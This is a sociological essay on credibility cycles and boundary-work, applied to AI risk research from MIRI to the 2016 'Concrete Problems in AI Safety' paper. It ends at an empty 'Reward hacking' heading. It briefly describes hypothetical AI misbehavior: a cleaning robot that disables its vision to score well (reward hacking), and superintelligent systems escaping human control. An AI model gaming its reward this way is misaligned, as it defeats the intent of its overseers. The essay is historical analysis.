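# Credibility cycles and boundary-work in the AI safety field

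## The credibility cycle and boundary-work

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. The name usually refers to a community that focuses mostly on very capable systems and the catastrophes they might cause. Other researchers, many of whom call their subject AI ethics, study bias, injustice and other harms from systems already in use. Both groups issue warnings, but people sometimes treat one group's warning as science and the other's as speculation. This must be partly because of the evidence for each warning, but few people outside a field can check its evidence. They go by who is speaking, where the work appeared and whether other scientists accept it, so a research community has to build credibility in these areas.

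Two ideas from the sociology of science offer useful terms for discussing the AI safety field. The credibility cycle describes how scientists turn results into recognition, recognition into money, and money into further results. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar introduced it in 1979 in *Laboratory Life*, a book based on long observation of a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute. Boundary-work is scientists' effort to mark some activities as science and others as something else. Gieryn (1983) set out the idea with three historical cases in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. No published study appears to have traced the credibility cycle through AI safety research, so whether the two models explain the field's rise remains an open question.

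### Reward and credibility

Latour and Woolgar started from the way scientists talked. The researchers in the laboratory described their careers in the language of business, with investments, returns and opportunities. Five times in interviews, a researcher drew a curve for the growth of a discipline and used its slope to explain why he had entered or left it. One man leaving research for teaching weighed together the $100,000 he would need to equip a laboratory, the funding policy of the state he was moving to, and when his next papers would come out. The researchers also mentioned credit almost daily, and they talked about it like a currency, as something a person could exchange, share, steal, save or waste.

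Latour and Woolgar drew on the same interviews to reject the view that scientists work for the reward of recognition from their peers. Interviewees mentioned credit when they talked about the past, the structure of the group or who had been first to a discovery, but hardly mentioned it when they talked about their data or their plans. When asked why they had come to the laboratory or chosen a problem or a method, none of the twenty gave credit as a reason. Latour and Woolgar also suspected that their own presence had inflated the amount of talk about credit, since scientists who cannot discuss technical details with an outsider tend to fall back on gossip. Nothing in the interviews supports the possible objection that scientists hide their real motive, which would require every remark about reliable data to be a disguise.

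Credit can mean recognition of merit, but it can also mean being believed, having influence that rests on the confidence of others, or having the reputation for solvency that allows a business to borrow. Latour and Woolgar built their model on these other meanings. They distinguish credit as reward, which recognizes a past achievement, from credibility, which is a scientist's capacity to be believed and so to obtain the means to do more research. A prize is mostly reward, while a fellowship is mostly credibility, because the funder supports future work by someone who has shown that they can produce publications.

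Their main illustration is the career of a researcher they call Dietrich, who had a medical degree but gave up medicine for research. He chose Munich over Bern for graduate study because it had more prestige. At a congress in Eilat he decided that neurophysiology was promising and not yet crowded. The best researcher in the field turned him away but sent him to a colleague, who offered to support him for a tenured post if he localized a certain enzyme in the brain. The colleague expected this to take a year. The question was still open when Dietrich told the story, but the work had given him a dissertation, several papers and the post. Earlier researchers had purified the enzyme a thousandfold and called it pure. Dietrich purified it thirty-thousandfold and showed that it was still impure, which he said with a laugh made him the world expert on it. He next wanted to map the brain, but this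 required an antibody that could only be made from a truly pure sample. He moved to Houston, where someone claimed to have such a sample, and found that there were no data behind the claim. He then won a fellowship to the institute that Latour and Woolgar were studying, where a senior colleague happened to put him to work on peptides (short chains of amino acids), which were in far more demand. Soon he had offers from Germany of laboratory space, technicians and independence.

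After ten years Dietrich received fewer than eight citations a year and had no awards, which is a poor record if judged by rewards. He had done well in credibility, though, with good credentials, credible data from two kinds of method, and a place in an active field at a rich institute. The German offers were capital rather than a prize for the enzyme work. He would have to put that capital quickly into new instruments and new papers, and he would lose his standing if those came to nothing.

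His colleague Sparrow had the opposite fortune. Sparrow arrived with average credentials, and his first paper at the laboratory was cited hundreds of times because he had synthesized a hormone-releasing factor that mattered for research on sterility and birth control. His next seven papers were cited nineteen times in total. When he tried to set up on his own in another area, he had no grant money, no space and no more personal credibility than when he arrived. The credibility behind the famous paper belonged to his six co-authors and the laboratory, so he could not take it with him. The institute dismissed him. Ranking the two men by their most-cited papers would have wrongly put Sparrow first.

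### Six resources and the conversions between them

In its usual form, the cycle has six resources: money, staff and equipment, data, arguments, publications, and recognition. Latour and Woolgar call the exchange of one resource for another "conversion".

Money becomes staff and equipment. The hormone laboratory was expensive, with fifteen unqualified technicians, five senior technicians and eight researchers with doctorates, as well as automatic pipettes and radiation counters. The technicians did not take part in the cycle as investors, because their salaries paid for labor and could not be reinvested in a research program. Investors needed a doctorate, and five young technicians left during the study to get one. The director had so much credibility that he no longer worked at the bench and instead made sure that other people's work went into promising areas.

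A laboratory turns staff and equipment into data only when they function. One researcher complained about how much the laboratory had invested in a substance for which it still had no good assay, the test that measures a substance's activity. The researcher added that the man in charge of the assay would be out of a job if he could not get it to work. An article still to be written and any return on the money already spent also depended on the assay.

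Data become arguments only if they can persuade someone. Two scientists stood at a counter reading off samples. The younger thought the figures looked good. The older replied that figures not much above 100 were noise, and that with so much noise one could not convince people, by which he meant good people. He treated the reliability of the data and who needed convincing as a single question, though a philosopher might want to separate them.

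Scientists turn arguments into publications, which bring them recognition. Besides prizes, recognition includes calls from colleagues, accepted conference abstracts, and listeners who believe a scientist more easily than before. It can also come in unexpected ways. One researcher had supported the results of an eminent man in another field when many people thought they were garbage. In return, the eminent man invited him to meetings where he could get to know people in that field, which was new to him.

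Researchers then turn recognition back into money, in large part through the curriculum vitae, which Latour and Woolgar compare to a corporation's annual budget report. A committee uses a candidate's degrees, posts, past grants, former supervisors and publications to estimate what information he or she is likely to produce, and funds the candidate on that basis.

Scientists in the model succeed by going through the cycle faster and on a larger scale, much as a firm succeeds by increasing the circulation of its capital. No stage is the goal, so the model does not depend on any view of what scientists want. Whether they want to get tenure, relieve suffering or simply know the truth, they have to pass through every stage.

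Latour and Woolgar argued that scientists take an interest in one another's work because they need other people's results to produce their own. Diabetes researchers, for example, had been unable to separate the effects of insulin on a patient's glucose from those of another hormone, glucagon. In 1974 scientists in an unrelated field isolated somatostatin, which suppresses glucagon. Diabetes researchers took it up at once because it removed a source of noise from their experiments, and whether they rewarded the discoverers was secondary. Latour and Woolgar thought that earlier accounts had left out this demand for results. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom had likened papers to gifts, given in the unspoken expectation of recognition, and Pierre Bourdieu had likened scientists to businessmen competing for a monopoly of scientific authority.

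Somatostatin also illustrates how a claim becomes a fact. Scientists first mention a new finding with qualifications, such as who reported it, what method they used, and that it may not hold up. Latour and Woolgar call these qualifications modalities. As supporting documents accumulate, other scientists drop the qualifications and simply state the finding. A clinician who gives a patient somatostatin to suppress glucagon goes further by relying on the finding as a tool.

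Until a claim reaches that point, scientists judge it together with the person who makes it. One researcher injected a rat with a peptide that a friend had reported to be more active than endorphin. He bet beforehand that it would have no effect, because the records he saw at the friend's laboratory had made him uneasy. He was right, and both the peptide and the friend lost credibility. Credibility can also far exceed what the data support for a time. Another interviewee remembered a field that boomed after a single striking experiment. Expectations rose so high that people published pure speculation and had it accepted. Then replications failed, and researchers began to leave, including the man who had run the original experiment.

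### Who counts as a scientist

Everyone in the hormone laboratory had already gained admission to science or worked for someone who had. Boundary-work concerns how people gain that admission and how others keep them out.

Philosophers had long looked for a property that sets science apart. Auguste Comte proposed reasoning combined with observation. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that observation could in principle refute a scientific theory. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed to the norms of scientific communities, such as organized skepticism. By the early 1980s many scholars had concluded that the search had failed, since each proposed property either also existed outside science or did not describe what scientists do. Gieryn observed that people in practical settings still separate science from non-science every day. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum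 and leave out alchemy. The US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Money and careers depend on these decisions, so Gieryn set the philosophers' question aside and studied how scientists describe science when they want something from the public.

Gieryn defined boundary-work as attributing selected characteristics to science in order to draw a social boundary that marks some intellectual activities as non-science. The characteristics may concern scientists themselves, their methods, their knowledge, their values or how they organize their work. Gieryn identified three goals that boundary-work can serve. Expansion means trying to take over territory that another profession holds. Monopolization means excluding rivals who also claim to be scientists, usually by labeling them "pseudo" or "amateur". Protection of autonomy means trying to prevent outside control,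 often by blaming people outside science for harmful uses of knowledge. Scientists can also use the same rhetoric against each other to distinguish one discipline or theoretical school from another.

Boundary-work is connected to the credibility cycle. Gieryn thanked Woolgar for conversations that helped him develop the idea, and he also described scientists exchanging their authority for resources and power. Neither text explicitly joins the two models, but one natural way to do so is to say that the boundary determines who may enter the cycle.

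#### Tyndall and expansion

In Victorian Britain, scientific skill did not guarantee a living. In 1874 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley complained that no amount of proficiency in his subject was sure to be "convertible into bread and cheese". His friend John Tyndall, a professor at the Royal Institution in London whose post required him to give public lectures, spent much of his career trying to change this. The churches were one obstacle, because they had authority over what people believed about nature and influence over what universities taught. Engineers and mechanics were another, because they had built the steam engines and telegraphs, and many Britons thought they had done it without help from scientists.

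When Tyndall contrasted science with religion, he described science as useful, empirical, skeptical and free of emotion. British governments of the time asked the Church of England to call days of public prayer against cattle plague and cholera, and the clergy credited prayer when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid. Tyndall encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital, so that someone could compare the death rates before and after. Nobody carried it out, but the proposal caused a furious argument over who had the right to explain natural events.

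To distinguish science from mechanics, Tyndall instead described it as theoretical. The brewer knew from long experience which conditions produced good beer, but he did not know why, and he could not find the cause when a batch went sour. In Tyndall's account, the mechanic wanted money, whereas the scientist wanted knowledge. He also argued that science, like Homer's *Iliad*, did not have to be useful, because it disciplined the mind and belonged to high culture. This seems at odds with his praise of science's usefulness when he argued against the clergy, and Gieryn gives two reasons for it. Politicians such as Gladstone held that industrialists could pay for research that led to profitable inventions, so a case for public money had to rest on something other than profit. Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the country's elite, were also more likely to make room for science as a form of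 culture than as a way of getting rich.

In the decades after Tyndall's death in 1893, scientists established themselves throughout British education, and by 1914 public spending on civil research had reached £2 million a year, or 3.6 percent of civil expenditure. Gieryn writes only that the ideology "seems" to have helped. He is right to be cautious, because the sequence of events doesn't show how much was due to Tyndall's lectures and how much to everything else that made governments want science.

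#### The phrenologists and monopolization

The case from Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century concerns rivals who called themselves scientists. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, each responsible for a mental faculty, and that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. Their leading local advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The anatomists of the city's medical school wanted to exclude him from science, and the two sides disputed three points.

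Combe and his critics disagreed about the reach of science. Combe thought that phrenology could settle religious and political questions. The anatomists, who wanted peace with the church, said that such ambitions had corrupted his judgment. The two sides also disagreed about method. Combe insisted that phrenology rested on experience like any other science, and his critics replied that its theories were too vague to test. The philosopher William Hamilton did test one claim. Combe held that the cerebellum governed sexual activity and was larger in men than in women, but Hamilton's experiments indicated that it was larger in women. Combe answered that Hamilton's measurements had no bearing on phrenology because it was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Finally, they disagreed about who should judge phrenology. Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practical anatomist who would stake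 his reputation on it. Combe said that the experts had already made up their minds, told his audiences to observe nature for themselves, and compared himself to Galileo.

The anatomists won, and Combe failed to obtain the chair of logic at the university or to form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed discussion of phrenological questions. Scientists later accepted some of the ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, the anatomist who had founded phrenology, into respectable physiological psychology, even though they had excluded the phrenologists.

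Gieryn argues that the anatomists excluded phrenologists to protect their reputations, their place in the university's division of labor, their authority as experts and the goodwill of the church. These stakes were real, but the phrenologists' theory also failed when somebody tested it by measurement. Because the phrenologists had both the weaker evidence and the weaker institutional position, this case alone cannot show how much each contributed to their exclusion.

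#### The National Academy and autonomy

By the 1980s American scientists had authority and public money, and their concern was to keep control of both. Officials in the Reagan administration believed that the Soviet Union was building up its military strength partly with American research. In August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due for presentation at a meeting of optical engineers in San Diego, although none of the blocked papers was classified. The next month a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, with members from science, industry and government, published a report on scientific communication and national security. (Sociologists later gave the name boundary organization to standing bodies that answer to both scientists and government.)

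The panel separated a core of science from its applications. Scientists in this core worked at universities, sought knowledge for its own sake, and shared theory and evidence but no instructions for building hardware. The panel argued that very little military technology had reached the Soviet Union through their exchanges, and blamed equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade instead. It warned that restrictions would drive researchers away from sensitive subjects and cut Americans off from fields in which Soviet scientists were strong, such as plasma physics. It argued that the country would be safer if it stayed ahead, which required openness and better funding for scientists. The panel added that federal support for universities had stopped growing about fifteen years earlier.

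Gieryn noticed that the panel distinguishes sharply between basic and applied research when it wants to keep government controls away from universities, but blurs the distinction when it wants to remind legislators that basic research leads to technology and deserves funding. He could not yet say whether the panel's argument had worked. A few months after the report appeared, the administration began reviewing how to control publication of sensitive but unclassified papers, and he conceded in a footnote that boundary-work does not always succeed.

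#### No accusation of bad faith

Gieryn took care that his account not be read as an exposé. He drew on two older theories of ideology, each of which he thought incomplete. In one, associated with Marx and Karl Mannheim, groups use ideas to advance their interests. In the other, associated with Talcott Parsons, ideologies are a response to strain, the conflicting demands that people in a given role have to meet. Science really is both pure and applied, and both theoretical and empirical. Anyone may inspect it, but only experts can judge most of it. These tensions give scientists more than one true description to choose from, and their interests guide the choice. Tyndall was not lying to the clergy or to the engineers. Gieryn argued that treating such descriptions as mere inventions would mean assuming a very gullible public and a very cynical scientific community. So when someone points out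 that a scientist has drawn a boundary where it suits him, the charge may well be true, but it leaves open whether the people beyond the boundary were doing good science.

### Objections to the cycle, and evidence from other fields

Other sociologists soon criticized the credibility cycle. *Variation in Valuation* (Hessels, Franssen and colleagues, 2019) reviews the main objections before testing the model on new cases. Karin Knorr-Cetina argued in 1982 that economic models of this kind treat scientists as if they lived in a sealed system, although they constantly deal with people outside their specialty. She also objected that people often act without calculating the outcomes. Richard Whitley complained in 1983 that the cycle left out the structure of scientific communities. The model describes individual researchers who chase short-term gains and change their aims whenever circumstances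 change, but it does not explain how a whole field comes to pursue shared goals.

Hessels and colleagues answered the charge of isolation by placing the cycle inside an institutional environment, in which funding agencies, policymakers, students and the general public all have some influence over what converts into what. They answered Whitley similarly, arguing that a field's collective principles are present in the institutions that govern the conversions. They replied to the objection about calculation that the cycle is an analyst's model of the steps researchers go through, and does not require the researchers themselves to calculate.

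The reply on calculation has some support in *Laboratory Life*, where Latour and Woolgar say their model does not depend on any theory of motives. But they were less careful elsewhere and wrote of the "precise and complex calculations" behind Dietrich's career, so Knorr-Cetina had not simply misread them. The answer to Whitley limits what the cycle can explain. If institutions set the terms of every conversion, then institutions explain much of what scientists do, and the cycle mainly helps researchers locate the conversions that need explaining.

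Another difficulty was that the model came from a single laboratory in a single science. Hessels and colleagues therefore studied four research groups in the Netherlands, one each in social science, geoscience, mathematics and the humanities. They interviewed about ten people for each group, read its research proposals and evaluation reports, and sat in on a couple of meetings. They found a cycle in all four groups, but its form varied.

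The geoscientists came closest to the original cycle. They collected soil samples from the bottoms of lakes and oceans, analyzed them with costly instruments, wrote articles together and counted citations. Their leader, who often sat on grant committees, expected an applicant for one European grant for established researchers to have at least 500 citations. The mathematicians had no data, so they went straight from staff to arguments. A good proof could earn recognition among peers before a journal accepted it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in an open online archive in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal, but mathematicians recognized it. Hiring and grant committees still looked for publications in highly ranked journals, so the group had both an informal and a formal system of recognition.

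The social scientists often worked with surveys that other people had already collected, which also let them skip a stage. When they did collect data, the data themselves could bring recognition. The group's leader had helped to start a large survey that researchers elsewhere used and copied, and she said it gave her prestige but no publications. A younger colleague spent two years on a new survey with hardly any time to publish, and the leader rewarded this service with another contract. The pressures of the cycle could also distort the research. One associate professor admitted that, because most journals do not want results without statistical significance, the group would search its data for another factor that was significant.

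In the humanities group, the leader's reputation partly substituted for money, since scholars around the world contributed to her database without substantial payment. Recognition was harder to convert into grants than in the other groups, and younger scholars hoped it would lead to a permanent post with some time for research. Scholars in the humanities also took longer to complete a round of data, argument and paper, which the social scientists and geoscientists could do in a year or two.

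Hessels and colleagues were most struck by the finding that money can produce recognition directly. In all four groups, researchers who won a prestigious grant gained standing from the award itself, before doing any of the work it paid for. That standing made the next grant easier to win. Scientists can therefore accumulate money based on their promise while completing only a small part of the cycle, and inequality between researchers grows. However, the study covered only groups with an excellent reputation, each of which had at least one member with a grant or prize worth about €2.5 million. Such people are well placed to notice that large grants bring prestige, but they can reveal less about how the cycle stalls. Sparrow's career in the original study remains the better guide to that.

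None of the four groups relied much on industry or on other funders that expect direct benefits. An earlier comparison, *Practical applications as a source of credibility* (Hessels and van Lente, 2011), covers some of the same issues in three fields of academic chemistry in the Netherlands. Since 1975, funders had increasingly wanted practical applications from the chemists, while evaluators who counted publications and citations had favored basic research that good journals would publish.

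In catalysis, the study of substances that speed up chemical reactions, the two pressures were compatible, and links with industrial applications helped chemists at many steps of the cycle. In biochemistry, where the important questions were still fundamental, practical applications hardly helped. Hessels and van Lente attribute the differences to whether a field has powerful users who can afford to invest in academic research with distant benefits. Environmental chemistry falls in between. A practical agenda helped environmental chemists get funding, but it did not help them publish prestigious papers or win recognition from their peers.

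## AI risk research outside machine learning, 2000 to 2015

AI researchers drew boundaries around their science long before anyone asked whether research on AI risk belonged inside it. Their longest dispute was over neural networks, systems of simple connected units that learn from examples. The rival school, symbolic AI, wrote programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes a long period in which the symbolic school mocked and ostracized neural network researchers.

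### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research held a press conference for the perceptron, a learning machine designed by Frank Rosenblatt. In a computer simulation, it correctly judged whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. It could not have told a square from a triangle of similar size, because it compared how far images overlapped and ignored their shape. The *New York Times* nevertheless reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. One scientist later called Rosenblatt "a press agent's dream", but Rosenblatt complained that such coverage did little for scientific confidence in his program.

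*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on interviews with participants to trace how the symbolic school won. *Computers and Thought* (1963), the main collection of early AI papers, left out neural networks because its editors thought progress there was "barely discernible". Rosenblatt, a neural network researcher, also lacked a rich patron, as ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, chose symbolic AI. A former official at the Office of Naval Research recalled that the office had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions.

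In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, motivated in part, according to Olazaran, by the way agencies were allocating research money. The book proved what a machine with a single layer of adjustable connections could not do. It offered only a pessimistic intuition about machines with several layers, as Rosenblatt's colleague David Block pointed out in a review, but most readers took it as a verdict on the whole approach. Minsky said in 1981 that ten years had gone by without another significant paper on the subject.

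Olazaran argued in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that the growing institutions of symbolic AI produced this reading of the book. He is persuasive about the extension from single-layer to multilayer networks, which no theorem supported. But researchers had not yet found a good way to train multilayer networks, so a funder in 1969 also had a technical reason to doubt them.

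By the mid-1980s, neural network researchers had a method called back-propagation, and their number rose from about 200 to about 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Bernard Widrow, who had worked on neural networks around 1960, went to a conference in Utah in 1986 and heard a speaker credit him with an old result. Nobody there recognized him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself.

Computer scientists then lost interest in neural networks again. By the early 2000s Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun were among a small group still committed to them, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio is awarded the ‘the Nobel Prize of computing’*. In 2004 a Canadian research institute began paying for the three to meet regularly. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered the ImageNet image-recognition competition and almost halved the next-best error rate. When the three later won the Turing Award,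 the highest prize in computing, Hinton called it a kind of acceptance that "this stuff isn't crazy", according to University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*.

By 2015, some of the most influential people in machine learning had spent years on the field's margins and then returned to the mainstream by winning a contest on terms their opponents accepted. Researchers making claims about machines that did not yet exist had no such contest to enter.

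The AI researchers whom risk researchers wanted to persuade also disagreed about what counted as science in their own field. For *Thinking science with thinking machines*, Hoffman (2015) observed two AI laboratories in the same American computer science department between 2004 and 2007. One built programs that reason by analogy and relied mostly on federal grants. The other worked on information search and had ties to companies and investors. Each lab's idea of "real science" excluded the other's work.

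### Donors, essays and readers

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. For several years its staff mostly explained AI risk to the public and to intellectuals and helped run a conference called the Singularity Summit, according to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later assessed the institute. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these concerns in academic work. A paper he wrote in 2003 popularized the thought experiment of a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, and his book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum where Yudkowsky published a long series of essays on rationality.

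The institute's central argument was that a machine vastly more intelligent than people would reshape the world to suit its goals, and people could not stop it. Human values are a tiny subset of the goals a machine could have, so the institute expected the result to be catastrophic unless the machine's designers took great care. It therefore wanted a theory of "Friendly" AI before anyone built such a machine.

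The six resources of the credibility cycle fit this community fairly well, with some substitutions. The money came from private donors. The institute had a budget of $541,080 in 2009, when it lost $118,803 to theft, and an income of $1.6 million in 2015. MIRI (2016) announced a $300,000 gift from one individual but still depended on other donors to fund its planned growth. Some backers may have been paying for something other than the research. Karnofsky (2012), co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, noted that supporters often cited Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but that neither seemed to have publicly endorsed the institute's specific arguments.

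The Singularity Institute used the money to pay for people's time, and it judged those people by its own standards. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, one participant recalled that the institute gave visiting fellows internal points for conference papers or karma, the score that LessWrong readers give to posts. Luke Muehlhauser joined as a research fellow in September 2011 and soon became executive director, although he had no management experience and, as another commenter put it, "essentially zero external status".

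AI risk researchers outside machine learning at first wrote essays rather than collecting data. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a typical essay by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that machines might one day improve their own design and leave human intelligence far behind. After 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to proofs. Much of this work was on logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. Work can be accepted as science without data. The Dutch mathematicians whom Hessels and colleagues studied had none, but they had peers who could recognize a good proof and cared about the problem it solved. Few people outside the institute had the background to judge its work, and even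 fewer agreed with its choice of problems.

The community also relied on its own channels for publication and recognition. Karnofsky thought the staff published little for their number and spent much of their time on forum posts and rationality training. Their writing did find readers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, said its staff were the first to bring the problem to his attention. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with helping to draw them into the field.

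Recognition then brought in more money. In 2012 a commenter asked why donors should pay for a freedom that every researcher dreams of. One of the institute's researchers answered that some people liked the earlier papers and thought the topic was the most important in the world. For the scientists Latour and Woolgar studied, a grant committee would have made a similar judgment from a curriculum vitae. Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that the institute had survived years of weak management only because the funding kept coming.

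Donations could keep a community going for a long time, but other scientists could learn very little from them about the quality of the research. In the Dutch groups, a prestigious grant raised a researcher's standing among colleagues, presumably because they respected how it was awarded. Supporters of the institute often told Karnofsky that its goal justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both rejected this argument, but donors who accepted it had no need to find out whether the research was any good.

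In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and consulted four technical advisors and eight outside academics about them. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The clearest exception was a paper published at a conference on theorem proving, which one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Altogether, the output seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisors agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the modern form of neural networks.

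MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. Even if that was true, a university hiring committee would not have had those discussions either. Open Philanthropy declined to give MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave $500,000, still the largest grant MIRI had received. It did so partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and partly to recognize MIRI's early work in describing the problem, though few computer scientists had accepted MIRI's answers.

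### How AI researchers described the work

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their field. Its members, listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

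In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides, Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, later recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel felt they were too alarmist. His first point is close to boundary-work, since it concerns who gave the warnings rather than whether they were right. But he also recalled that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. Neural networks had produced much of that progress, so neural network researchers, once outsiders in machine learning, probably did more to make the risk believable than the people who had been writing about it.

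Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known dismissal in February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that contrasts him with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Fortune (2016) reported that he made the comparison again in March 2016. He said he did not object to other people forming committees on the subject, but he did not want to be on one.

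Ng spoke as one of "those of us shipping AI technology", treating experience building systems as a qualification for judging the risk. But the people building AI were themselves divided. The same article mentions that Demis Hassabis had insisted on an AI ethics board when Google bought his company, DeepMind. Still, the contrast with Musk and Hawking had some basis. Galanos (2023) concludes in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* that few AI specialists took part in the period's public debates, and that prominent people without technical expertise did much to spread both the utopian and the catastrophic visions.

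David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said AI risk was "very fringe" among academics until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared her colleagues' suspicion to what people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Both were speaking to Transformer many years later, and two recollections are weak evidence about a whole profession. But Open Philanthropy gave a similar account in 2016. It believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and that some avoided technical work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI.

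### A theory with nothing to test

The more serious critics engaged with the argument itself. In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed it with Tallinn and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply at all to what happened (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, edited transcript). Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that the actions people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

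Karnofsky's 2012 post focused on the lack of experiments. He wrote that even if the institute had a formal argument that its machine was safe, and a hundred of the most qualified people in the world had checked it, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. He quoted a forum member's comparison with cryptography, where specialists still find errors in security proofs, or in the definitions of security behind them, after decades of practice, whereas a theory of Friendliness would have to be right the first time.

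Tallinn had already answered that the lack of a test was the reason to start early. He put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and he thought that a sudden leap to superhuman machines would leave no time for correction. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, for whom an uncertain search for a cure is better than none. Karnofsky replied that when people understand a danger too poorly to prepare for it usefully, they should work on other problems. The two disagreed less about how much anyone knew than about whether to start work despite knowing so little.

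Karnofsky also doubted that an advanced AI had to be an agent with goals. Google Maps calculates and displays routes, and the user decides whether to drive. He argued that an advanced AI that worked like this would be much safer, and that researchers could use it to test their ideas. One commenter on his post replied that the mathematics of a safe tool would not be much easier to get right than that of a safe agent. Another, a system administrator, said that he routinely wrote programs to answer a question and, once they proved reliable, let them act with as little human input as possible. The second reply was more useful because it described a practice that people could already observe.

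After reading a draft of the post, Muehlhauser accepted much of this. He wrote that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or based on mistakes that the institute had not clearly addressed in writing. The parallel with phrenology is limited because nobody in 2012 could examine a superintelligent machine the way Hamilton had measured brains.

The most influential reply within computer science came from Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. In *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a short comment for the website Edge in 2014, he wrote that the concern was machines becoming very good at making decisions in pursuit of a badly specified objective, not machines becoming conscious or evil. If the objective covers only some of the things people care about, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values. In 2015 Ng was still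 arguing against the idea of evil and sentient machines, which Russell had already said was not the concern. Russell also reminded those who thought the danger was centuries away that Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms. The story shows that eminent scientists can be badly wrong about timing, but it is not evidence that advanced AI was near.

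In 2015 academics who wanted to work on AI risk could apply for conventional research grants. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, invited proposals and had $6 million to distribute. Amodei, who had found the whole framework too vague four years earlier, helped Open Philanthropy review the applications. The money could not cover all the promising ones, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, and Open Philanthropy offered to add to the fund.

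## Restating the worry as machine learning problems, 2016 to 2021

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treated AI risk as a matter of accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior that results from poor design. Six machine learning researchers wrote it. Dario Amodei, the early critic of "friendly" AI, now worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, with Chris Olah and Dan Mané. Paul Christiano was at Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and John Schulman was at OpenAI, a new laboratory in San Francisco. The Future of Life Institute's grants supported Christiano while he worked on the paper.

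"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase in its path (a negative side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its vision (reward hacking). It should throw away candy wrappers but keep lost phones, and nobody has time to check every such decision (scalable oversight). While learning to mop, it may put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). Habits learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

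None of these problems requires a superintelligent machine, and the paper proposed experiments that researchers could already run. To study side effects, they could build a simulated room where a program must move a block past vases without being told to avoid them. The layout would change each time so that the program could not memorize it. To study distributional shift, they could train a speech recognizer on standard recordings and test whether it can detect when it is likely to be wrong about noisy or accented speech.

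### Reward hacking

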